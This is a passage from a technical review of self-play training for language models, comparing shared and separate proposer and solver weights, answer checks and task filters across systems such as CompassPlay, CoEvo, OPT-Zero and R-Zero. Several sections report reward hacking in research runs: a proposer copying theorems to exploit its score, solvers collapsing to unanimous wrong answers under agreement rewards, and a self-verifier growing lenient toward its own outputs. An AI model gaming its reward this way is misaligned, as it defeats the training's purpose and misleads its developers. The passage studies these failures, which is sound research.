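where ⟨g, h⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. The step helps with the reference problems if the inner product is positive and hurts if it is negative.

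The inner product also grows with the length of g, so a task could score highly just by having a large gradient. CompassPlay removes this effect by using the cosine of the angle between the gradients, ⟨g, h⟩ / (‖g‖‖h‖). Suppose there are only two weights and h is (1, 0). A task with gradient (3, 4) scores 0.6, and a task with gradient (0, 2) scores 0. Doubling the first gradient to (6, 8) doubles the inner product from 3 to 6 but leaves the cosine at 0.6. If the solver gets each task right half the time, Absolute Zero's reward is the same for both.

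In the coding experiments, one network plays both roles, and the reference set contains 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The proposer never sees these problems. It receives the cosine as its reward only for tasks that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

Over three runs, the average score in the last quarter of training was 58.4 in coding with the new reward and 56.9 with Absolute Zero's. In mathematics, the averages were 50.4 and 47.7. The mathematics scores varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points for CompassPlay.

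The gradients also take time to compute. A full CompassPlay run took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the baseline. After 40 GPU-hours each, CompassPlay was behind in both coding and mathematics. After 69, it led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. Much of its final advantage therefore depends on training for longer.

The proposer's better information comes partly from outside the self-play loop, since the reference problems indicate which skills are worth improving. The proposer and solver do not need to share weights for this, because the training program can calculate the solver's gradients whichever network wrote the task. The same paper also used the method with separate copies to prove theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

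In the Lean experiments, the proposer sees a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a related one. The reference gradient comes from the solver's proof of that first theorem. This created a loophole because a copy of the theorem would produce a very similar gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem in the prompt. In an earlier check, most were the same theorem with different names.

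Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty almost eliminated the copying. With this change, the solver proved as many theorems in 93 iterations as it had in 150 with a difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. But by iteration 150 the totals were almost equal, at 2,031 and 2,010 out of 3,323. Each method had only one run. The copying shows that a proposer can learn to exploit a detailed score about the solver without writing anything that teaches the solver.

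### Can a network predict its own success?

Any advantage a shared network has in choosing tasks could come from information about its own abilities that no outside score provides. While solving a problem, a network might represent how uncertain it is, or that the problem is of a kind it usually gets wrong. It uses the same weights to propose tasks, so this information might influence the tasks it writes. A separate proposer has this information only about the starting model, so it becomes outdated as the solver trains.

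Absolute Zero's prompts do not tell the proposer that the "test subject" is the same network, so they do not encourage it to consider its own abilities. In one output that Zhao and colleagues report, a Llama model planned a program that would keep "machine learning models such as Snippi guessing", as if it were writing for a different system.

There is some evidence that training makes a network's behaviour more sensitive to difficulty. Chae and colleagues found that an Absolute Zero model gave longer answers to hard questions than to easy ones, and that its base model did so to a lesser extent. But harder programs usually take more steps to work through, and the model may write longer answers for that reason alone, without having predicted its chance of success.

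In a direct test of self-knowledge, two trained networks would each predict both networks' success rates on a set of new tasks before either attempts them. If each network predicts its own results better than the other network predicts them, that is evidence of self-knowledge. A network that predicts both sets of results better is just better at predicting difficulty. With separate copies, one could compare the proposer's predictions of the solver's success with the solver's own predictions. The papers on Absolute Zero, PopuLoRA and CompassPlay report no such test.

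A network might accurately predict the solver's performance when asked, yet not use that knowledge when it writes tasks. To check this, researchers could train a shared network only on solving outside problems, then have it propose tasks without any new scores for its proposals. If its tasks became harder to match its improved ability, and a proposer copied before this training did not write equally hard ones, the shared weights would have carried useful information from solving to proposing.

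## What does the solver gain from learning to propose?

Writing a valid task may take some of the skills needed to solve one. Someone who composes a chess puzzle, for example, has to work out the winning line. If the same holds for a language model, practice at proposing also improves solving, provided that both roles use the same weights. With separate copies, training the proposer doesn't update the solver, which is the copy tested on benchmarks.

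Proposing can also provide practice that solving can't. A solver learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong. A proposer can start from a fact the model has already learned and build a problem from it, so it can practise correct reasoning about material it would get wrong if it started from the question.

### One causal chain, written in both directions

Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026), a different team from D²Evo's, trained a single network in *CoEvo* to trace effects back to their causes. They tested it mainly on diagnosing faults in buildings' air-handling units, but also on medical and legal cases. Suppose a valve sticks, making a cooling coil too cold and then the air supply too cold. The solver is given only the readings and has to reason backwards from them, although cold air could have several causes. The proposer starts with the stuck valve and works forwards, so it only has to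 predict what each event leads to.

The proposer writes its scenario in a fixed formal vocabulary, as a root cause and a chain of effects. A rule engine, a program that applies hand-written rules about the subject, computes the resulting readings and accepts the scenario only if they identify the chosen cause. Fixed templates then turn the readings into a description, and another program checks that the description includes every reading and doesn't reveal the cause.

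The solver writes several chains of reasoning for each scenario, and the rule engine marks each step as valid, as a violation, or as not covered by its rules. When two chains contradict each other, the network has to name a check that would resolve the contradiction, and the engine runs that check on the full scenario. The solver earns reward for identifying the right cause with enough evidence, for valid steps, and for claims that hold up under these checks.

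The proposer gets no reward for an invalid scenario and a reward of 1 + αψ for a valid one. Here α is a constant, and ψ is the fraction of the scenario's causal links that the solver's attempts disagreed about and that the engine could settle. If a chain has five links and the attempts disagree about two that the engine can settle, ψ is 0.4. If every attempt makes the same mistake, ψ is 0, so the proposer gets no extra reward for that failure.

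The argument for sharing weights is that the solver must work backwards through the same links that the proposer writes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by also training a separate model for each role. On 3,942 industrial cases, Qwen3-8B with shared weights reached 92.67% path correctness, 3.6 points higher than the separate models. To count as correct, a path must have the right cause, valid steps throughout and enough evidence for the conclusion.

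The untrained model scored 23.01%, so separate models still achieved about 95% of the improvement seen with shared weights. The difference looks larger in terms of remaining errors, because about 7 cases in 100 failed with shared weights and about 11 with separate ones.

CoEvo's result rests on almost 4,000 test cases, so the choice of questions adds only about half a point of uncertainty to each score. This makes it a firmer measurement than D²Evo's gain of one or two points from sharing. Variation between training runs is harder to judge, because CoEvo's main text gives the separate version's result in one line, without its training settings or how much its results varied. Like R-Zero, Tool-R0, PopuLoRA and D²Evo, CoEvo also did best with the arrangement its designers chose.

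### Easier forwards than backwards

CoEvo's design assumes that working forwards is easier than working backwards, and Zhang and colleagues checked this before training. The untrained network scored 29.5 points higher working forwards than backwards in the industrial domain, 26.4 points higher in the clinical domain and 21.2 points higher in the legal domain.

These gaps support using the network as a proposer, because it can build scenarios it cannot yet diagnose. They are weaker evidence that proposing teaches it to solve. Multiplying 53 by 71 is much easier than factoring 3,763, but practice at multiplication helps only a little with factoring. Practice at proposing should help more when proposing and solving depend on the same facts, such as what a stuck valve does to a coil.

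The 3.6-point difference suggests that something like this happened. Practice at proposing may have improved the solver's answers directly, or practice at solving may have improved the proposer, which then wrote better scenarios. A third version could distinguish these explanations by training the solver on both roles' outputs while a separate proposer writes all the tasks. The solver would then practice proposing without any change in who writes its tasks.

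Freezing CoEvo's proposer lowered the score by 9.3 points. Separate models scored 5.7 points higher than the version with a frozen proposer. If the frozen proposer was a copy of the untrained model, those 5.7 points came from letting the proposer learn, and the other 3.6 came from sharing one network.

For R-Zero after 45 solver steps, the same subtraction gives a gain of 4.1 points from a proposer that learns and a loss of 3.6 from sharing the network. For Tool-R0, it gives a gain of 6.2 and a loss of 17.4. The scores come from different tests, so the sizes of these effects are only roughly comparable. Still, a proposer that learns helped by about the same amount in all three systems, while the effect of sharing ranged from a moderate gain to a large loss.

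### Problems that come with a worked solution

OPT-Zero, the system described in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, links the roles more tightly because its proposer must also solve the problem it sets. In one early problem, a factory makes two products, A and B. Each unit of A earns $5 and takes 2 units of raw material and 4 hours of labour. Each unit of B earns $4 and takes 3 units of material and 2 hours. The task is to find the most profitable plan using at most 120 units of material and 100 hours of labour.

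The proposer writes this story, a formal version of it (with constraints such as 2A + 3B ≤ 120), and a program that calls Gurobi, a standard optimization package, to find the best plan. The solver sees only the story and has to write its own formal version and program. If the factory can make fractions of a unit, the best plan is 7.5 units of A and 35 of B, for a profit of $177.50.

The proposer's reward is a product of three factors:

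R = validity × correctness × structure

Validity is 1 if the formal problem has a best solution and 0 otherwise. Correctness is 1 if the proposer's own program finds that solution and 0.3 if it doesn't. Structure measures features such as how many variables the problem has and how closely the constraints connect them. A valid problem with a structure score of 0.8 therefore earns 0.8 with a correct program and 0.24 with a wrong one.

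This formula does not directly reward the proposer when the solver fails. The solver's results affect the proposer's reward only through the targets for problem size and complexity, which the system adjusts after each round to match problems of medium difficulty. This removes most of the opposition between the roles and means that the policy gradient reinforces correct solutions even while the network is training as a proposer.

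The OPT-Zero paper describes "mutual knowledge transfer" through shared weights as a key advantage of its design. It doesn't test a version with separate weights, so it cannot show that sharing is better, but one of its tests gives good evidence of transfer. Training the network only to propose raised its average on six solving benchmarks from 56.2 to 69.1. The network never trained on solving the tasks it wrote, so the gain can't be explained by their value as a curriculum. All six scores improved, and the score on a set of complex planning problems rose from 15.3 to 45.0.

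Part of what transferred may be the basic skill of writing a program that runs and prints a result in the required form. The proposer practises this, and the benchmarks count an answer only if the program does it. Another model, Qwen3.5-4B, averaged 13.8 before OPT-Zero's full training and 80.8 afterwards. A jump this large probably means that many of its early failures were errors of form rather than reasoning.

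In a further test, the researchers removed the worked program from the proposer's output, along with the correctness factor, and left the rest of the training unchanged. Accuracy over all 1,492 test problems fell from 90.3% to 87.1%. Leaving out the proposer's training lowered it to 84.3%, so about half of the benefit from training the proposer depended on the worked program. Removing the program did not make the solver's labels less reliable, because they come from Gurobi's solution of the formal problem, not from the proposer's program. But it may have changed which problems the proposer learned to write.

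Practice at solving also made the network better at proposing. When only the solver's outputs updated the network, the problems it proposed came with a correct program more often than before.

### Switching off one role's training

Much of the evidence that the roles help each other comes from experiments like these, in which researchers stop training one role, and the results are easy to misread. When a shared network isn't trained to propose, its tasks adapt less well to the solver, and its solving no longer benefits from practice at proposing. A lower score shows that the better tasks and the practice were useful together, but a separate proposer could have supplied the better tasks. Such a run may also involve much less training overall. In OPT-Zero, training the proposer takes 23 of the 73 hours.

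Stopping the solver's training is a better test of transfer, because any improvement in solving must then come through the shared weights. The table shows both kinds of run for OPT-Zero, Multi-Agent Evolve, and a third system with shared weights. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained this third system to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The scores are averages over 6, 22 and 7 benchmarks, respectively.

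| | Untrained | No solver training | No proposer training | All roles trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-Zero | 56.2 | 69.1 | 75.1 | 81.6 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | 55.3 | 57.8 | 57.9 | 59.9 |
| Search Self-play | 41.5 | 41.7 | 44.2 | 49.5 |

In OPT-Zero, training only the proposer added 12.9 points and training only the solver added 18.9. Training both added 25.4 points, but it might have added about 32 if the network had learned entirely different things from proposing and solving. So solving could also have taught the network some of what it learned from proposing.

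Multi-Agent Evolve trains one network as proposer, solver and judge. Turning off the solver's training lowered the score by 2.08 points, compared with 1.97 for the proposer's and 2.63 for the judge's. Without solver training, the network still made just over half of the full improvement, which is consistent with transfer from proposing, judging or both.

The judge's result is a reason for caution, however. The judge earns reward only for presenting its score in the right format, yet stopping its training caused the largest drop in performance. Practice at formatting a score is unlikely to improve reasoning more than practice at solving problems does. Training the judge may instead have helped by making its scores more readable, since Chen and colleagues found that unreadable scores often made the reward fall back to a neutral value.

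Chance could also explain much of the pattern. About half of each drop comes from two of the 22 benchmarks, and all three reduced versions did better than the full one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

### Transfer and interference in the same run

The average for Search Self-play barely moved when only the proposer trained, but this conceals two large effects in opposite directions.

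The proposer in this system receives an answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that leads to that answer. To check the question, a larger model must first answer it correctly from the documents the proposer found, mixed with four unrelated ones. The solver has to find the answer by searching, given only the question. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate.

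Three of the benchmarks contain mostly simple questions, and the other four contain questions that require several facts in sequence. The following scores are averages for each group.

| | Untrained | Proposer only | Solver only | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 48.2 | 57.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| Multi-step questions | 36.5 | 30.0 | 37.4 | 41.6 |

On simple questions, practice at proposing helped more than practice at solving. Lu and colleagues attribute this to general skill with the search tool, which both roles use. On multi-step questions, practice at proposing made the network worse. Most of that decline came from Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions, where accuracy fell from 51.2% to 32.0%. Accuracy on the other three sets fell by 0.2 to 4.0 points.

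One possible reason is that the proposer knows the answer from the start. It practises using the search tool, but not deciding which of several leads to follow when the answer is unknown. Choosing between leads matters much more when a question takes several steps.

Training both roles gave the best result on both kinds of question. Since training only the proposer made multi-step answers worse, the four extra points over solver-only training probably came from better tasks rather than from proposing skills that transferred to solving. When the proposer was not trained, the solver soon solved almost 90% of its tasks, and its accuracy on two outside benchmarks rose and then fell. A separate proposer might have kept the tasks hard without interfering with the solver's weights, but the comparison of training schemes did not include one.

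### What a separate proposer never practises

A separate proposer gets no practice at answering, so J-Zero can train its judge to rank the solver's answers above the proposer's. Chu and colleagues checked these preference labels with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, which compared each pair in both orders. Excluding ties, it chose the solver's answer in 87.9% of comparisons in the first round and in about 66% later.

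The first figure is high given that the solver had by then trained for only 15 update steps and the proposer for 5. Some of the gap may come from presentation, because a model can quickly learn to write fuller and better organized answers. Chu and colleagues attribute the later decline to harder tasks, on which both copies do badly.

These comparisons do not show that learning to propose made the proposer worse at answering, because the solver may have improved while the proposer stayed much the same. Comparing the proposer's answers with the untrained base model's answers on the same tasks could test this.

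The proposer can still help write good answers. In a second set of comparisons, J-Zero's proposer splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. Claude chose this combined answer over the solver's direct answer in only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round, but in more than half from the fourth round and roughly 70–80% later. Chu and colleagues attribute the change to the solver's growing ability to answer the parts. But the proposer wrote the final text, so it could evidently combine good partial answers into a good whole answer.

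A proposer that answers badly can do harm when its answers are treated as correct, as in Tool-R0. J-Zero benefits from the gap in quality between the solver's and proposer's answers, because it trains its judge on pairs of them. Leaving those pairs out of the training lowered the system's overall average from 37.59 to 36.62.

### Which tasks favour transfer?

Two features of a task might make transfer more likely than interference. This hypothesis is based on a few systems whose results were already known.

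The first feature is that both roles write the same kind of output. In OPT-Zero, both write constraints and a program, and in CoEvo, both write causal links in the same vocabulary. In R-Zero, the proposer writes a question but the solver writes a calculation. Absolute Zero falls in between, because its solver writes programs only for induction tasks.

The second feature is that a task earns full reward only if the proposer can also solve it. OPT-Zero cuts the reward by 70% when the proposer's program is wrong. By contrast, R-Zero does not use its proposer's answer, and Absolute Zero's proposer can write a valid deduction task without working out the output.

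Tool-R0 is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis. Its proposer has to write the correct tool call, in the form the solver will use, yet sharing weights did more harm there than in any of the other systems. One difference is that nothing outside the model confirms that the call is right, whereas Gurobi checks OPT-Zero's solutions and a rule engine checks CoEvo's scenarios. Tool-R0's proposer may therefore be practising plausible calls instead of correct ones. This explanation makes the hypothesis fit Tool-R0, but only by adding a third condition, that something outside the model checks the proposer's work.

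OPT-Zero would be a good system for testing this hypothesis, because its developers have already removed the worked program without changing the rest of the task. Researchers could train versions with shared weights and with separate weights, each with and without that program. If the hypothesis is right, sharing weights should help more when the proposer has to write the program.

D²Evo does not fit easily either. Sharing worked better there, but practice at writing questions at first made the shared network's answers worse and later hardly changed them, so the advantage did not come from an immediate benefit of that practice.

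## Do reliable answers and task filters matter more than separate weights?

The direct tests of sharing keep the answer check and the task filter fixed. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue for a version of the rival view that these two parts decide whether self-play lasts, and that sharing weights matters much less. They trained a shared network in seven ways, varying only how answers were scored and which tasks were allowed into training. On Python tasks, three versions learned and four collapsed, ending with far worse performance than the untrained model. All seven used one network for both roles, so sharing cannot explain the difference.

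### Seven versions of one shared network

The network, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes a Python program and an input for it, then predicts the output, as in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks. The strict filter admits a program only if it runs and returns the same output twice. With the filter off, any response that the system can parse enters the training pool.

Pu and colleagues used two kinds of solver reward. One is for matching the true output. The other is for agreement. The solver writes 16 answers, and the reward for each is the fraction of the 16 that match it. If twelve answers are 14 and four are 28, each 14 gets 0.75 and each 28 gets 0.25, regardless of what Python returns. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

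The researchers ran the same seven versions on a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. The untrained model scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the artificial language.

| Proposer's tasks scored against | Solver rewarded for | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | Strict | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | Strict | 0.67 | 0.63 |
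| Proposer's claim | Agreement | Strict | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | None | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's claim | True output | None | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | None | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | None | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the strict filter, a solver trained without true answers came within four points of one trained with them. Python still contributed to this result, because the filter uses it to run every program.

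Without the filter, the Python runs failed in two ways. The solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time. Within about 200 steps, their reward was near its maximum and their accuracy was near zero. Once all 16 answers match, every advantage is zero, so training no longer corrects the network.

The solvers rewarded for true outputs failed because the proposer gave them programs with no single right answer to learn. The output of these programs depended on incidental details, such as the order in which Python lists a set or the way it displays a decimal.

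This second failure cannot occur in the artificial language, because every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. In that language, the solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed close to the untrained model even without a filter, while those rewarded for agreement fell well below it. The test had only 150 questions per run, too few to distinguish 0.58 without a filter from 0.60 with one. The evidence for adding a filter to true answers therefore comes from Python, where tasks can be ambiguous.

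### A proposer that knows the answers

When the filter was removed and the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, scoring the proposer's tasks with true answers from Python made the network collapse in fewer steps than scoring them with the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a proposer with access to true answers writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to learn to agree with itself.

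That explanation is incomplete, because the same pair of rewards was stable with the strict filter, which admits only clean programs. Another possible explanation comes from the reward formula. If a program's output keeps changing, the solver can rarely match it, so the proposer earns close to the full reward of 1, and without a filter the program also enters training. In the artificial language, the version whose proposer used true answers finished higher than the one that relied on claims (0.38 against 0.18), so the paradox may not extend far beyond Python.

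### A filter that leaks

Pu and colleagues also tested partial filters, which let each faulty program through with a fixed probability, the leak rate. Both roles used the rewards that need no true answers. With a 5% leak rate, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was 0.651 with a 20% leak rate and 0.004 with a 40% leak rate.

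At 40%, a broader average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value (0.329 against 0.313), so it did not reveal the collapse.

A 5% leak in the filter did almost no harm when it was present from the start of training. Puzzlingly, when the researchers used the strict filter for 150 steps and then allowed the same leak, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict filter throughout. The paper reports one run of each, and results may vary a good deal between runs.

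### Two copies without an outside check

R-Zero has separate weights and a filter, but the filter only counts how many of the solver's answers agree. Even so, removing the filter lowered the mathematics average after three rounds from 49.07 to 47.35 and the general reasoning average from 31.15 to 26.69.

Neither the filter nor the second copy prevented a decline. The shared version declined from its second round on, and the two-copy version lost 2.6 points in its fourth, so using separate copies at best delayed the decline.

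Wrong labels are the obvious suspect, because they became more common as training went on. (The fall in label accuracy from 71.0% to 42.2% over four rounds uses Gemini as the judge. The fall from 79% to 63% over three rounds uses GPT-4o and a smaller sample, so the two series are not comparable.)

Yet 70.6% of the smallest model's labels were correct when its performance began to decline, compared with 48.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, based on grading with Gemini. Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors are not the main cause of the decline, and suggest that training only on self-made data also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases.

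However, the evidence doesn't rule out label errors as a cause of the decline. A larger model might tolerate more errors, in which case the error threshold would depend on model size. One could test this by keeping R-Zero's questions, replacing the labels with reliable answers, and checking whether the decline still occurs.

Some evidence suggests that problem variety matters too. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, describes Prism, which encourages the proposer to write problems in areas of mathematics that earlier rounds covered least. Prism beat R-Zero by 3.98 points on AMC, a set of competition problems, and by 3.68 on the Minerva benchmark.

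### DARC and the moving target

*DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) blames the feedback between the proposer and solver as well as the labels. In its toy model, a solver with ability φ succeeds on a question of difficulty τ with probability σ(φ − τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The proposer's reward is highest when that probability is ½, so its best choice is a question with τ = φ.

Suppose φ is 0 and the questions have difficulty 0.2. The solver succeeds 45% of the time, which is below the target, so the proposer's gradient pushes it towards easier questions. Training the solver then raises φ to 0.5, and its success rate on the same questions rises to 57%. This is above the target, so the questions should have become harder. If the proposer has meanwhile lowered the difficulty to 0.1, the success rate is 60%, even further from the target.

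Fan and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs whenever the questions are too hard for the solver by a margin smaller than its next improvement. They call it a structural instability of coupled training.

The harm is limited because a reversal can happen only when questions are already within one solver step of the ideal difficulty, and the proposer's next update, calculated against the new solver, points the right way again. The model therefore predicts a proposer that lags behind the solver and sometimes moves the wrong way, which is much milder than collapse. The model has no wrong labels, and it already gives the two roles separate parameters, so training separate copies does not remove the problem it describes.

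When Fan and colleagues reran R-Zero, the fourth proposer's questions were easier than the third's for every solver they tried, and the fifth's were harder again.

DARC trains the roles one after the other, so neither trains against a partner that is still changing. The proposer reads a document and a target success rate (80%, 50% or 20%), and its reward is higher the closer a fixed solver's success rate on its question is to that target. DARC then freezes the proposer, has it write all the questions, and trains the solver on them from easy to hard. To label a question, the solver's own network answers it several times with the source document, and the most common answer becomes the label. The solver then learns to reach that answer without the document.

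The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2 on nine benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for R-Zero, whose results Fan and colleagues took from an earlier paper. Better labels probably explain little of this difference. When reading the document made a difference to this model's answers, it helped in only 50.9% of comparisons. Going back to ordinary majority votes lowered the mathematics score by 1.7 points, and replacing the trained proposer with an off-the-shelf model lowered it by 1.2. The documents may have helped mostly by giving the proposer varied material.

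Matching the proposer to its solver was also not essential. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.9 in mathematics when it trained on questions from the 4-billion-parameter proposer, and 71.1 with a proposer of its own size. If a proposer needs so little information about its solver, sharing weights is less useful as a way to provide it.

### Answers taken from a text

PasoDoble, the system in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, gives its proposer a passage from a large collection of mathematical writing. The proposer writes a question and an answer. A separate solver trains on the question if more than 20% of its attempts, but not all of them, match that answer.

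This filter removes many bad answers. GPT-5 Mini judged the proposer's answer correct for 31% of the questions at or below the 20% limit and for 73% of those the solver trained on, so about a quarter of the training labels were still wrong. A 1.7-billion-parameter model nevertheless improved quickly for about 120 steps and reached its best score at step 360.

The paper tests the effects of answer reliability and weight sharing on that model, changing one at a time. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. Before self-play, a short phase of supervised training taught the models the required format.

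| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Solver before self-play | 24.63 |
| Two models, both trained | 38.27 |
| Two models, proposer frozen | 36.05 |
| One model in both roles | 35.10 |
| Two models, random reward for any answer in the right format | 32.18 |

Using one model for both roles lowered the score by 3.2 points, another direct test result in favour of separate weights. As in Tool-R0, a separate, frozen proposer gave better results than a shared one that was trained, though here by only one point. The shared model still improved by 8.4 points from its starting score of 26.70.

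Random rewards lowered performance by 6.1 points, about twice the drop from sharing weights. They also made the proposer's difficulty reward random, so wrong answers may not account for the whole drop. But more than half of the improvement remained even though the rewards carried no information about correctness. Much of what the solver learned was presumably how to finish with an answer in the right format, which requires neither good labels nor separate weights.

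### Proofs that cannot be wrong

Self-Guided Self-Play, described in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trains one copy of a model to write theorems in Lean and a separate copy to prove them. Lean checks every proof, so wrong answers cannot enter training. The proposer receives a theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related one.

The proposer's reward is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 minus the solve rate, but it is set to zero if every attempt fails or if the new theorem is among the easiest 30% of its batch. The second is a score from the Guide, a third copy of the model, for how relevant the new theorem is to the unproved one and how clearly it is stated. The Guide's weights stay fixed during self-play.

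Without the Guide, the proposer drifted towards theorems that were hard but not useful. More than 80% of its theorems ended in alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems. Its theorems' conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver had more provable tasks to train on than it did with the Guide, but it made less progress on the target theorems.

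The effect is modest. The researchers estimate from curves fitted to the runs that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The measure also counts every theorem the solver has ever proved, so it could not fall even if the solver got worse. Still, the drift is clear, and the reward for difficulty was enough to cause it even with perfect checking and separate weights.

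In another test, the proposer ran without target theorems or the Guide. It generated many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

### A judge that keeps learning

J-Zero also uses separate copies, but many of its tasks, such as writing a resignation email, have no answer to check. Over ten rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's average rose from 44.91 to 54.38 on benchmarks with checkable answers and from 9.58 to 20.81 on open-ended ones. When Chu and colleagues reran R-Zero for comparison, it performed best after two rounds.

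The judge accounted for much of the difference. With a frozen judge, J-Zero stopped improving after about three rounds and finished at 52.72 and 16.37. Chu and colleagues think the solver had reached the limit of what a fixed judge could distinguish. When the judge kept learning, its accuracy on the hardest comparisons in an independent test also rose from 85% to 90%.

The judge, however, starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model trained to predict which responses people prefer. On the checkable benchmarks, J-Zero finished 3.1 points above R-Zero's best average even with the judge frozen, and letting the judge learn added another 1.7 points. J-Zero and R-Zero also train on different kinds of task, so the 3.1-point gap can't be credited to the judge alone. It does suggest that knowledge from the judge's earlier training accounts for part of J-Zero's long run of improvement.

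### A shared network with a rule engine

CoEvo combines shared weights with a check that the network cannot influence. On 600 industrial scenarios kept out of training, the share of correct reasoning paths rose from 41.3% to 92.1% over eight rounds and levelled off in the last two.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced parts of the system one at a time. Replacing the rule engine with votes among the network's own answers lowered the score on the main industrial test by 13.9 points, to 78.79%. Using a trained model to judge individual steps lowered it by 4.4 points, slightly more than the 3.6-point drop from using separate weights.

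Voting did not cause a collapse, and the network still achieved about 80% of the full improvement. If the engine still certified the scenarios in this test, the result resembles the filtered runs of Pu and colleagues, in which agreement worked tolerably well on tasks that had been checked by other means.

A partial rule engine did better than voting. The network still reached 85.6% with only half of the engine's rules available during training. The engine gives no reward for a step its rules don't cover, whereas voting always produces a result, even when most of the answers share a mistake.

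*Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), which applies self-play to images and text, also tested both factors separately. Giving each role its own adapter lowered the main average by 0.44 points, from 86.85 to 86.41. Freezing the part of the system that verifies answers lowered it by 1.73 points.

In CoEvo and *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, changing the check had about four times the effect of switching between shared and separate weights, and in PasoDoble about twice. These ratios depend on what each team swapped. Replacing a rule engine with votes is a drastic change, so a milder one would have produced a smaller ratio. Tool-R0 is a large exception, because sharing weights lowered its score by 17 points, more than voting lowered CoEvo's.

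### When the network is its own checker

When one network both writes the answers and checks them, it is hard to treat weight sharing and answer checking as competing explanations for the results. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trains one network to follow instructions and to verify whether its responses meet a checklist. The verifier can become more lenient towards the network's own responses, which raises the rewards without improving the responses. The remedies include training the verifier on examples with known verdicts and taking several votes on each item. With these remedies, the best score on an instruction-following test was 75.56%, up from 73.89%.

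In a system like this, sharing weights makes the check less reliable. Something similar may have happened in R-Zero, where the shared version produced less accurate labels than the version with two separate copies. If so, it would be a mistake to ask whether sharing or checking matters more, because less accurate labels would cause part of the damage from sharing.

A self-checking model can also be too strict. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) studied models that judge their own solutions to logic puzzles. A 4-billion-parameter model accepted only 52% of the correct solutions in a sample before training and 62% afterwards. Models trained on their own verdicts improved but still performed well below models trained with a perfect checker.

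### Running out of useful tasks

Reliable answers protect a solver from learning mistakes but don't keep the tasks difficult. PopuLoRA's shared adapter stalled on trivial programs even though Python checked every answer.

Pu and colleagues saw learning stop in their stable runs too. With true answers and the strict filter, the network learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440 while it reused stored tasks, and then hardly at all. Late in the strictly filtered run with agreement rewards, fewer than 1% of new proposals entered the pool. Loosening the filter did not help, because too few tasks had a suitable difficulty. The researchers recommend adding tasks from outside or planning the difficulty differently.

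Progress can also stall when the proposer and solver are separate copies. In Self-Guided Self-Play, a frozen proposer kept writing the same range of theorems until the solver had learned most of what it could from them. Acikgoz and colleagues report that weaker models in Tool-R0 often stop improving within a few rounds, despite separate weights and rules that check each task.

The change can be abrupt and easy to overlook. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter solver's success rate on its proposer's tasks jumped from 50% to 86% between the first and second rounds, exceeding the filter's upper limit of 70%. Measures of repeated wording stayed flat, so the tasks looked as varied as before. The paper's remedy, which blocks a random part of the proposer's vocabulary, kept the tasks more diverse and let them keep changing in later rounds.

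The algorithm that trains the solver can also leave the proposer without reward. When Self-Guided Self-Play used CISPO, which compares answers within a group as GRPO does, the solver's attempts at each theorem became nearly identical. Most theorems then had a solve rate of 0 or 1, and the proposer gets no reward for either. With a different algorithm, the attempts stayed varied and the proposer kept learning.

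Further training may achieve little once the model has nothing more to learn from the tasks. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), training then resembles self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own outputs.

### Sharing and checking in the same experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to vary both the weights and the answer check. CoEvo, PasoDoble and *Perturb, Repair, Verify* each change only one of the two, and Pu and colleagues use a shared network throughout. It is therefore unknown whether sharing does more harm when the labels come from votes.

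Python tasks would suit such an experiment because the same program can have both a true output and a majority-vote label. Researchers could train models with shared and separate weights, each with true outputs and with votes. All four versions would need the same task filter, since Pu and colleagues found that the filter alone can decide the outcome. Suppose sharing weights lowered the score by four points with votes and by one point with true outputs. Three of the four points would then depend on the labels, and a better check would recover them without a second copy. If sharing lowered the score by four points either way, the cause would have to be the weights or the tasks.

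The runs would also have to be long. R-Zero's two copies showed no obvious problems for three rounds, and the filtered runs of Pu and colleagues stopped learning only after more than 400 steps. Recording the solve rate and label accuracy throughout would help show whether a version that stopped improving had learned wrong answers or run out of hard tasks.
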